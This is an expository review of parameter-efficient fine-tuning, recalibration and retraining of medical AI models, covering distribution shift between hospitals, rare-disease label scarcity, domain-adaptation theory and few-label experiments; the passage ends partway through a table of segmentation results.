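# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and retraining of medical AI for rare diseases and changing clinical data

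## The models, the ways to adapt them, and what changes between hospitals

Medical AI increasingly starts from a foundation model. Developers pretrain this large model on broad data, and others adapt it to particular tasks, such as detecting cancer on a mammogram, outlining a polyp in a colonoscopy image or suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's record. Adaptation usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes only a small set of existing or added weights, and its best-known form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Critics object that PEFT, though it takes less computation, still needs labels from experts, and that hospitals must repeat it whenever the scanner or the patient population changes. The objection is most serious for rare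 diseases because they have few cases.

A hospital might have a pretrained model, a new scanner and forty labelled cases, and need to decide what to train and how often. A label is the correct answer for a case, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an expert's outline of a tumour. Retraining is any repeat of weight training after the first version of the model, whether it changes all the weights or only a small added file. The hospital needs to know whether adaptation requires labels, whether each site has to repeat it, and whether anyone can check the result without labels. A hospital could adapt a model without labels and then be unable to tell whether the adaptation worked.

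Pretraining needs few labels or none. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the usual approach, self-supervised learning. The developer hides parts of an image and trains the model to fill them in, or trains it to match two altered copies of the same image. This produces an encoder, which summarises an image as a list of numbers. Connecting those numbers to a diagnosis is a separate step that normally requires labels.

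### From no training to training everything

The least demanding option is to use the model without training it. In zero-shot use the model gets a task with no labelled examples, and in few-shot use it gets a handful. With a language model, the examples can go in the prompt. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a head-scan report. The zero-shot prompt asks whether the report describes bleeding inside the skull and, if so, what type. The few-shot prompt puts two other reports and their answers before the same question. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, but someone still had to read and label the two example reports. Researchers also use "few-shot" for training on a handful of cases, so a method described that way may or may not change the weights.

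Recalibration adjusts the model's output probabilities, or the threshold above which a case counts as positive, without changing what the model has learned. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears, both depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the old threshold flags too many people.

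In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside human readers at 12 screening sites in London. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on older images. But at the original threshold, the system marked 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Even after this adjustment, the second service's rate was about twice the human rate.

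Recalibration sometimes doesn't require labels. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) adjust a model's scores on a new scanner so that their distribution matches that of scores from a reference scanner. On one unfamiliar mammography scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651, and about 250 unlabelled cases were enough. On two other scanners, it mostly changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity without changing the index. The method assumes that the patients examined on both scanners include a similar mix of sick and healthy people. If a hospital really has more cancer, matching the distributions would tend to remove that difference from the scores. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also cannot change the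 AUC, so recalibration cannot fix a model that can no longer distinguish diseased from healthy patients. When labels are available, *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends fitting the recalibration on one group of patients and testing it on another.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen model. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training the probe can neither improve nor damage it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) showed that full fine-tuning did better than a linear probe on data like the training set, but sometimes did worse on data that differed a lot from it.

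Bias-only tuning goes slightly further. Many layers of a neural network compute a weighted sum and then add a constant, called the bias term. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) train only these bias terms and a final classifier, less than 0.1% of the weights in the language models they used. With the smaller of their two BERT models, the average score over a standard set of language tasks was 82.4, against 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 with the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning did better when training data were plentiful. Ben-Zaken and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that fine-tuning mostly exposes what a model already learned in pretraining. If that is right, fine-tuning is likely to work less well for a disease that barely appears in the pretraining data.

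Prompt tuning trains a few extra inputs and leaves the existing weights unchanged. In *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), these inputs are lists of numbers that enter a frozen vision model together with the image. Training finds the numbers from labelled examples, and unlike a written prompt, a person cannot read them as text. Another PEFT method inserts small new layers, called adapters, between the existing ones. The term "LoRA adapter" instead refers to the small file of weights that LoRA learns.

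Full fine-tuning has the most capacity to correct a mismatch between pretraining and the task, but also to memorise a training set of forty cases. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the model learns only from the task's own data. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared several of these options for outlining polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. Their foundation model was the smallest version of DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million ordinary photographs without labels. The networks they trained from scratch, called U-Nets, had about a third as many weights but took 300 passes through the polyp images, compared with 40 or fewer for the adapted models.

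| Approach | What training changes | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | A one-layer decoder that draws the outline | 385 |
| BitFit | All bias terms, plus the decoder | 51,841 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Small corrections to 24 matrices, plus the decoder | 74,113 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Larger corrections to the same matrices, plus the decoder | 590,209 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 22,056,961 |
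| Plain U-Net from scratch | A separate network, from random weights | 7,763,492 |

In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among frozen, parameter-efficient, partial and full updating. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how carefully each study set up the losing method. In an early run by Kutlusan and Li, the fully fine-tuned model looked clearly inferior when trained with a single flat learning rate for its encoder and a fixed fifteen passes through the data. They attributed the result to this training protocol and replaced it with a better one.

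### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the method for language models, but it applies to any network built from weight matrices. Call one pretrained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns. Instead of changing W₀, LoRA learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the pretrained model.

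The rank limits what the correction can do. Suppose the input to the matrix is a list of 384 numbers and the rank is 32. A compresses the 384 numbers into 32, and B expands those 32 back into 384. Two inputs that A compresses to the same 32 numbers get the same correction, however different they are, and the correction can move the output in at most 32 independent directions. The frozen W₀ still acts on the full input. The rank does not limit the size of the change, so even a small adapter can alter a model's behaviour drastically if its entries are large.

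Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful changes to a pretrained model have low rank. For GPT-3, a language model with matrices of up to 12,288 rows, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. Medical images may need a higher rank because they can differ greatly from the pretraining data. Kutlusan and Li found that the amount of adaptation needed depended on the kind of image.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in the two thin matrices as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. Kutlusan and Li applied LoRA to DINOv2-Small, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them in a series of attention blocks. They adapted two matrices in each block. The query matrix helps determine how strongly each patch draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what content passes between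 them. Each matrix is 384 by 384, or 147,456 weights. A rank-32 correction has 32 × (384 + 384) = 24,576 weights, one sixth as many. Correcting two matrices in each of the 12 blocks takes 589,824 weights. The decoder adds 385, for a total of 590,209, or 2.7% of the model's 22 million. Most of the saving comes from not training the other matrices. At rank 192, the two thin matrices would have as many weights as the square matrix they correct.

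After training, the hospital's engineers can multiply B by A, scale the product and add it to W₀ once. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model takes no extra computation to run. Subtracting the same scaled product restores W₀, so the engineers can swap one site's adapter for another's. Inserted adapter layers slow the model because the computation has to pass through them in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older language model, took 20% to 30% longer with such layers when it handled one short input at a time. However, a merged model can serve only one adapter's task in a batch.

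### Which costs fall and which remain

LoRA's largest saving is in training memory. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, stores two running averages for each weight it trains and none for frozen weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so 100 versions plus the shared model take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. Training became only about a quarter faster because every example still passes through the whole network.

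These figures somewhat overstate LoRA's advantage for small medical models. At four bytes per parameter, all of DINOv2-Small takes up about 88 megabytes, and the weights LoRA trains take up about 2.4. One small file per site is convenient, but a hospital could store a hundred full copies of the model on a memory stick. For a model this size, the reason to use LoRA has to be accuracy or ease of management.

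PEFT still requires labeled data. Hu and colleagues write the training goal for full fine-tuning and for LoRA as the same sum over pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and the two differ only in which weights may change. PEFT may need fewer pairs to reach a given accuracy, but experiments have to establish this. A hospital can sometimes generate substitute labels. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines layers of the retina and failed on scans from an older device. The researchers retrained it on outlines the original model had produced, and the example they show is accurate. One example is not enough to establish an error rate, which would take expert outlines to compute.

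Testing also needs labeled cases, and the number needed does not depend on how many weights were changed. Suppose ten of the hospital's forty cases are diseased and the adapted model finds nine. The estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. This calculation also assumes that none of the forty cases were used for training. Screening requires more cases because few of the people screened have the disease. Among the 9,266 women in the London deployment, screening detected 73 cancers. Phuntsho and colleagues state that the number of trained weights does not show whether validation is sufficient or how large the regulatory burden is. Only 173 of their 705 studies had a confirmed external test, meaning a test on data from institutions that contributed no training data, and only ten reported on calibration or uncertainty.

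The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and expert outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 0.8. A good average can hide lesions that the model missed, so Kutlusan and Li also count the images in which a model drew nothing.

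### What differs between hospitals, and within one over time

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In imaging, the obvious source is the scanner. Kelly and colleagues found that their system would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine from the same manufacturer. The two machines imaged different women, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap. Software can also cause errors, even when the patient is the same. Ong and colleagues exported one retinal image in three file formats and ran the same model on each. The model outlined the eye correctly in one version, broke the retina into pieces in another and missed a membrane in the third.

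Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* lists staining and slide scanners as causes of colour differences between pathology images from different centres. Imaging protocols also vary. The prostate model in *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* needed a new threshold when its home institution changed one type of scan sequence. At outside institutions, the model still extracted useful information without retraining, but the old thresholds would have given clinically unacceptable results.

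Patients differ in age, ancestry and other illnesses, and hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and at what stage. The proportion of malignant cases varied widely across the datasets in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, from 27 of 103 at Emory University to 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The two benign cases in that last set are too few to estimate specificity. Stage matters because a model may have been trained without examples of advanced disease. When Ong and colleagues applied a model developed on healthy eyes to people with macular degeneration, it labeled a detached layer as the tissue it was supposed to outline.

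The same image can also be labelled differently at different hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of centres that follow different grading scales, or where trainees label the images at one site and senior radiologists label them at another. Changing the image will not reconcile these labels.

Models that read patient records face changes in coding and treatment practice. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* reports that the statistical profiles of both surviving and dying patients differed before and after a switch in disease codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The timing does not prove that the new codes caused the difference, since other things change over the same years. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists new blood tests, new treatments and the replacement of paper records among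 the causes of both gradual and sudden shifts. A model that learned the risk of death before an effective treatment arrived will overstate that risk afterwards, even if the records are accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether these differences oblige a hospital to retrain. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* proposes a lighter routine, in which the hospital takes a broadly trained model, validates it on local data, adjusts the threshold where needed and keeps monitoring.

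### Rare diseases

In Europe, a disease counts as rare when it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. A hospital serving half a million people would have at most 250 patients with such a disease in its area. Many rare diseases are much rarer, and one that affects 1 person in 100,000 would have about five patients in the same area.

Not all of those five will have a label. Rare diseases often go unrecognised for years, during which the patient's record carries a wrong diagnosis or none, so a model trained on that record learns the mistake. Confirming the diagnosis may require a specialist whom only a few centres employ. Privacy is a tighter constraint than usual, because an age, a town and an unusual diagnosis can be enough to identify someone. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) names privacy and the cost of annotation as limits on medical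 data in general, and both limits are especially severe for rare diseases.

When a disease is rare, even a fairly accurate test also produces mostly false alarms. With sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, screening 2,000 people for a disease that affects one of them would probably detect that person but also produce about 100 false alarms. Tools for rare diseases therefore more often rank possible diagnoses for patients whose cases already puzzle a doctor. The usual measure is Recall@k, the share of cases in which the true diagnosis is among the model's top k suggestions. If the right disease is among the first ten suggestions for 60 of 100 patients, Recall@10 is 60%.

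Pooling cases from many hospitals provides more labels but reintroduces the differences between hospitals. If most cases of a disease come from one specialist centre and most healthy comparisons come from elsewhere, a model can score well by recognising the centre's scanner rather than the disease. Federated learning reduces the privacy risk of pooling by letting hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. Jiao and colleagues note that differences between the sites' data still make this training slow to converge.

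## When a shift calls for new labels: the argument and the theory

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Decision Learning*, make the critics' case against fine-tuning most directly, and they include LoRA in it. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Supervised fine-tuning fits a model to a labelled sample.
2. The patients, scanners and practices that the model meets in use differ from that sample.
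3. The fit then fails.
4. Repairing it takes new labels and new training each time.
5. Rare diseases cannot supply those labels.

If all five are true, LoRA doesn't help much, because it saves computation and the shortage is of labelled patients.

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, add that curated datasets often under-represent rare conditions, and that fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at others. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the specialty, the population or the available data as it answers, without retraining. Their paper is a perspective article that describes this goal but does not test it. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (2026), makes the milder claim that fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval "can scale poorly". Zhao, Zhao and colleagues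 (2026), in *From Exposure to Internalization*, call a fine-tuned model's reasoning "frozen" because it stays fixed after training. They say it falls behind changing guidelines and often fails when a patient's symptoms don't resemble the training cases.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but the labels don't have to come from experts. *RareAlert* (2026) describes a language model that estimates the risk of a rare disease from clinical notes. Its developers had several other language models assess each case, used machine learning to combine the assessments into a calibrated risk score, and fine-tuned a small model to reproduce the scores. Nobody annotated the training targets by hand. However, calibrating a risk score normally requires knowing which patients turned out to be ill, so the developers probably used confirmed diagnoses for that step. Li, Liu and colleagues also need some labels.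 Their method doesn't change the model's weights, but it uses 100 labelled brain scans to choose the prompts.

### Three kinds of shift

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but whether a difference calls for new labels depends on what has changed. Let X be what the model sees, such as an image or a record, and Y the correct answer. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(Y given X) is the chance of each answer for a particular input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses these quantities to define three kinds of shift.

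| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Developers train a model on elderly patients and a hospital uses it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic |
| Prevalence shift, or label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but it looks the same in each patient |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | A new guideline changes the diagnosis for patients with the same findings |

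A hospital without labels can observe only P(X), which may not be enough to tell these shifts apart. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) discusses a pneumonia model whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, let 1% of patients in August have pneumonia. Of those, 80% cough, and so do 10% of everyone else. So 10.7% of all patients cough, and about 7.5% of the coughing patients have pneumonia.

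In January, 20% of patients cough. If this is covariate shift, perhaps because of smoke in the air, a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as in August, and about 1.7% of all patients have it. If it is prevalence shift, pneumonia is causing the extra coughs, and about 14% of all patients have it, including 57% of those who cough. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data exactly. The hospital could probably tell them apart by testing twenty coughing patients, because it would expect one or two cases of pneumonia under covariate shift and about eleven under prevalence shift.

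### Corrections that need no new labels

Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can adjust each score with Bayes' rule and leave the model alone. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population ÷ odds of disease in the old one)

Suppose a model trained on a population where 10% of patients were ill gives an image a score of 50%. The score's odds are 1, and the odds of disease in that population are 10 to 90, or 1/9. In a new population where 1% are ill, the odds of disease are 1/99. The new odds for the image are therefore 1 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3%. The evidence in the image is as strong as before, but the disease was much less likely to begin with. Guan and colleagues give an example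 in the other direction, in which a sepsis model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. By the same formula, its score of 50% should become 69%.

The hospital may not know the new prevalence. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases, using the fact that the share of patients a model flags depends on its error rates and on how many people are ill:

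share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The old labelled data give the model's sensitivity and specificity, and the hospital can count the patients the model flags, so prevalence is the only unknown. The model can be inaccurate, provided three assumptions hold. The disease must look the same in both populations, every disease in the new population must have appeared in the old data, and the model's outputs must differ between the diseases it is meant to separate.

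All of these assumptions are harder to rely on for rare diseases. For example, a model might have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, or 0.05%. If a new scanner lowers the specificity to 98.9% and nobody notices, the formula gives a prevalence of about 0.16%, more than three times the true figure. Lipton and colleagues also bound the squared error of their estimated weights, the ratios of new to old prevalence. Even for a perfect classifier, part of the bound grows with the inverse square of the rarest disease's share of the training data, a factor that is 40,000 times larger for a share of 1 in 2,000 than for 1 in 10. The bound is a worst case, and developers can reduce the problem by adding patients with the disease to the training set.

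The usual correction for covariate shift is to retrain on the old labelled cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new patients. Each case's weight is P(X) at the new hospital divided by P(X) at the old one. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for this method that holds when P(Y given X) is unchanged and weakens as the two populations become less alike. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training patients are under 40, but half of the new hospital's patients are. Those 50 cases then carry half the total weight, so the training set is in effect much smaller. If the old data contain no patients under 40, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

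*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how little the covariate-shift assumption guarantees by itself. In one example, each case is a point on a line. Training cases lie at odd-numbered positions and have the answer 0, while new cases lie at even-numbered positions and have the answer 1. No position occurs in both sets, so P(Y given X) never changes and the assumption holds. When the positions are close together, a model that divides the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets. Yet the threshold model that best fits the training cases gets nearly every new case wrong. The paper also gives pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves performance on one and badly hurts it on the other.

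Concept shift usually requires new information about the answers, but not always new expert labels. If a guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that defines a disease, and the old records contain the measurement, a program can relabel the old cases. But if specialists have started to read a certain shadow on a scan differently, they have to provide the new labels. Context switching would not remove the need for new information. Li, Reis and colleagues describe it as applying existing knowledge flexibly, not acquiring new knowledge, and they concede that unlabelled data cannot replace targeted supervision where a model must interpret subtle clinical signals.

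### What unlabelled data cannot estimate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general limit on how badly a model can do at a new hospital. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples of unlabelled data grow, it is:

error at the new hospital ≤ error at the old hospital + ½d + λ

The old hospital's labels give the first term. The second, ½d, measures how much the two hospitals' data differ with respect to the kind of model in use. For any two models of that kind, the rate at which their predictions disagree may differ between the hospitals, and ½d is the largest such difference over all possible pairs of models. This requires no labels, because it only compares the models' predictions with each other. In practice, researchers approximate this kind of quantity by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' data apart.

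The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single model of that kind can achieve. Calculating it requires correct answers from both hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have exactly the same mix of images, 20% of which show a borderline finding that the first hospital grades as disease and the second grades as healthy. Any model must be wrong about the finding at one of the two, so λ is at least 20%, even though ½d is zero. A model that is perfect at the first hospital is wrong about 20% of images at the second, and this error can't be detected from the images alone.

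This also limits methods that try to remove a shift by making the data from two hospitals look alike inside the model. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where this matching succeeds and the error on the original data is low, but the model still fails on the new data. For example, the method could match one hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that reducing the measured difference to zero may not be enough. Without labels from the new site, researchers usually just assume that the two sites' labelling rules are related, as *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) acknowledges.

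These results support the critics less than they may seem to. The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that the model fails. If a flexible network can tell two scanners apart perfectly from their background noise, the estimated ½d can reach 1 and the bound permits an error of 100%, although a diagnostic model that ignores the noise might work equally well on both. The impossibility theorems also concern worst-case guarantees, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that unlabelled data from the new site can, in some settings, reduce the number of labelled cases required, although the total number of cases required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

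A shift may call for only a few new labels rather than a whole new training set, because the hospital can keep using the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that minimises α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases). The penalty for the difference between the hospitals is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so it falls as α rises and the new cases count for more. But if there are only forty new cases, a high α makes the result depend heavily on which forty patients were sampled. The best α depends on the number of cases from each site and on how much the sites differ. When they tested this on classifying text by sentiment, intermediate values of α did better than using only old cases, using only new cases or weighting every case equally.

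### When the training method causes the failure

Part of the failure that premise 3 attributes to the new data can come from how developers fine-tune the model. A network turns its input into features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Developers usually start the head from random or zero weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar and colleagues prove for a simple linear network that full fine-tuning from such a start can damage good features.

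An example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, shows how this happens. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained model already computes exactly that sum as its only feature. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. At the hospital that supplies the training data, x₂ is zero for every patient.

A linear probe changes only v, which reaches 1, and the model is then right for all patients, including those elsewhere whose x₂ is not zero. Full fine-tuning changes v and the weights inside the feature at the same time. The training data contain no information about x₂, so its weight stays at 1. With small training steps, the weight on x₁ grows to about 1.27 and v stops at about 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But for a patient elsewhere it predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which understates the contribution of the second measurement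 by about a fifth, even though all the training labels were correct.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on real images, including animals, sketches and satellite photographs. On data like the training set, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probes 82.9%. On ten sets of shifted data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probes 66.2%. Stopping the training early didn't remove the gap on shifted data, even when they used that data to choose the stopping point. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model from there did remove it, raising accuracy to 68.9% on shifted data and 85.7% on data like the training set, with no additional labels.

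The theorem assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. Full fine-tuning did better on shifted data when the new images closely resembled the old ones, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. The features may well be poor for a rare disease that hardly appears in the pretraining data, so a hospital might have to accept some distortion for the model to learn the disease at all.

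LoRA limits how each matrix can change, so it might preserve more of the pretrained model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained language models on programming and mathematics and then retested their earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on those tests and a LoRA model of rank 256 scored 0.617. After similar training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 0.613 and 0.616. LoRA tended to learn less of the new subject.

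*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes LoRA's apparent advantage to the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the one rate that was best for learning the new task. In the 2026 experiments, which varied the rate and used the same training algorithm as in pretraining, some version of the fully fine-tuned model always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. A low learning rate seems to provide much of the protection against forgetting that people credit to LoRA.

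How much LoRA forgets also depends on its settings. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task, but that some choices of α (here LoRA's scaling constant) and learning rate made it forget more. They link forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the adapted matrix that resemble none of the directions in the pretrained one. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how large an update can be before these appear. Using this prediction to limit the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without reducing performance on the new task.

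Forgetting old tasks differs from failing on new data for the same task, however, and the evidence connecting the two is mixed. In *Beyond LoRA* (2026), the language-model versions that generalised best had relatively few intruder dimensions. But a fully fine-tuned image model had among the most intruder dimensions and still generalised best on one of two photograph collections. A hospital therefore can't assume that LoRA will protect against a shift without experiments on medical images.

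### Counting cases of a rare disease

Premise 5 is true of most single hospitals, but not of the world as a whole. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that over 6,000 rare diseases affect about 300 million people. That is an average of about 50,000 people per disease, though the number varies enormously between diseases. To collect 100 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000, a hospital network would have to cover about 200,000 people, even if doctors diagnosed every patient and every patient agreed to take part. For a disease that affects 1 in 100,000, it would have to cover 10 million.

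A model can help find these patients. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 90 of the 100 people who have the disease if it screened all 200,000, along with 1,999 who don't. Only about 4% of the flagged people would have the disease. That makes the model a poor diagnostic test but a useful way to collect labels, because specialists would examine 2,089 people instead of 200,000.

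Labels collected in this way show how many alarms are false, but not how many patients the model misses. The ten missed patients are among the 197,911 people it cleared, a rate of about 1 in 20,000. If specialists examined a random 1,000 of them, they would probably find no cases. To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs patients whom doctors have diagnosed in some other way.

Ten such patients are too few to measure sensitivity well. If the model detects nine of ten, as in the earlier example, even Wilson's formula, which is less cautious than the exact method, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%. Specificity is much easier to measure because healthy people are plentiful. If the model correctly identifies 990 of 1,000 healthy people as healthy, the interval is 98.2% to 99.5%.

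The problem returns with each shift. If the hospital replaces its scanner and the model then detects seven of the next ten patients, the new interval is about 40% to 89%. The new scanner may have worsened the model's performance, or the result may be due to chance. This uncertainty remains even if the hospital never changes the model's weights.

### Checking a model without labels

Guan and colleagues describe how hospitals can monitor a model without labels by comparing its current outputs with its earlier ones, such as how often it predicts each disease and how confident it is. This would catch a scanner that suddenly doubles the number of alarms. It would miss a concept shift that changes many of the correct answers but leaves the mix of inputs the same, because a fixed model would still produce the same mix of outputs. An outbreak can also change the outputs of a model that is still working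 properly, which hospitals could mistake for a failure.

A model that can be adapted without labels may therefore still need them for testing. *RareLens* (2026) describes a larger version of RareAlert, which the developers trained with LoRA at rank 8 to reproduce machine-generated risk scores and reasoning. They then tested it once on patients kept out of training, and they needed the record of who actually had a rare disease to calculate the AUC.

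## Experiments with few labelled images

Dutt, Ericsson and colleagues (2023) made the early case for PEFT in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Image Analysis*, with more than 700 experiments on six medical datasets. To test it with few labels, they trained on progressively smaller subsets of HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, from 7,511 images down to 75. With the smaller of two vision transformers, full fine-tuning was best on the whole set, but LoRA and BitFit matched it at half the data and outperformed it below that, LoRA by up to 6%. With the larger model, LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning starting at 80% of the data, but BitFit did so only below 20%. They concluded that PEFT helps most when data are scarce and the model is large.

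Their comparison across datasets supports this less clearly. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of diseased cases the model detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The largest gain came on the smallest dataset, 584 breast ultrasound images, where an ordinary image network scored 0.72 with full fine-tuning and 0.94 with a method that only rescales and shifts each layer's output. But the same network's second-largest gain, from 0.75 to 0.85, came on 9,852 eye images for glaucoma, and no PEFT method beat full fine-tuning on 5,809 skin photographs, so the number of images can't fully explain the gains.

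In *Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Segment Anything Model for Biomedical Imaging*, Teuber, Archit and Pape (2025) found that PEFT had no advantage for outlining objects when there were few training images. They used nine PEFT methods to adapt the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general outlining model, to six microscopy and six medical datasets. Full fine-tuning typically improved the results most. LoRA was the best PEFT method overall, though the ranking varied between datasets. They then cut the microscopy training data to a single image, plus one for validation. Full fine-tuning still matched PEFT, and did better when the images differed most from those SAM was trained on.

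The two studies may disagree because a labelled image supplies far more labels in one than in the other. When the task is to classify whole images, 75 images supply 75 labels. A single microscopy image can contain many outlined cells, so it supplies thousands of labelled pixels. Teuber and colleagues also trained SAM's decoder in full with every method, so even their PEFT versions had many trainable weights. Kutlusan and Li call the disagreement unresolved and designed their own experiments on shrinking training sets partly to address it.

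Phuntsho and colleagues describe another outlining experiment, in which rank-4 LoRA trained 68,100 weights and full fine-tuning trained 62.1 million. LoRA was slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty, so training fewer weights does not always help most when labels are fewest.

### Choosing the settings also takes labels

Developers usually choose LoRA's rank by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on labelled cases held out of training, but a hospital with five cases can't easily spare any. In *Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation for Few-Shot Organ Segmentation*, Baklouti, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) therefore compared methods without validation data. Their model had been trained on 2,048 CT scans to outline 29 structures, and they adapted it to five parts of the heart that were new to it. All the methods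 trained the decoder but differed in how they treated the encoder.

| Method | Average Dice score, 5 scans | Average Dice score, 10 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LoRA | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| LoRA with automatic rank | 0.50 | 0.78 |

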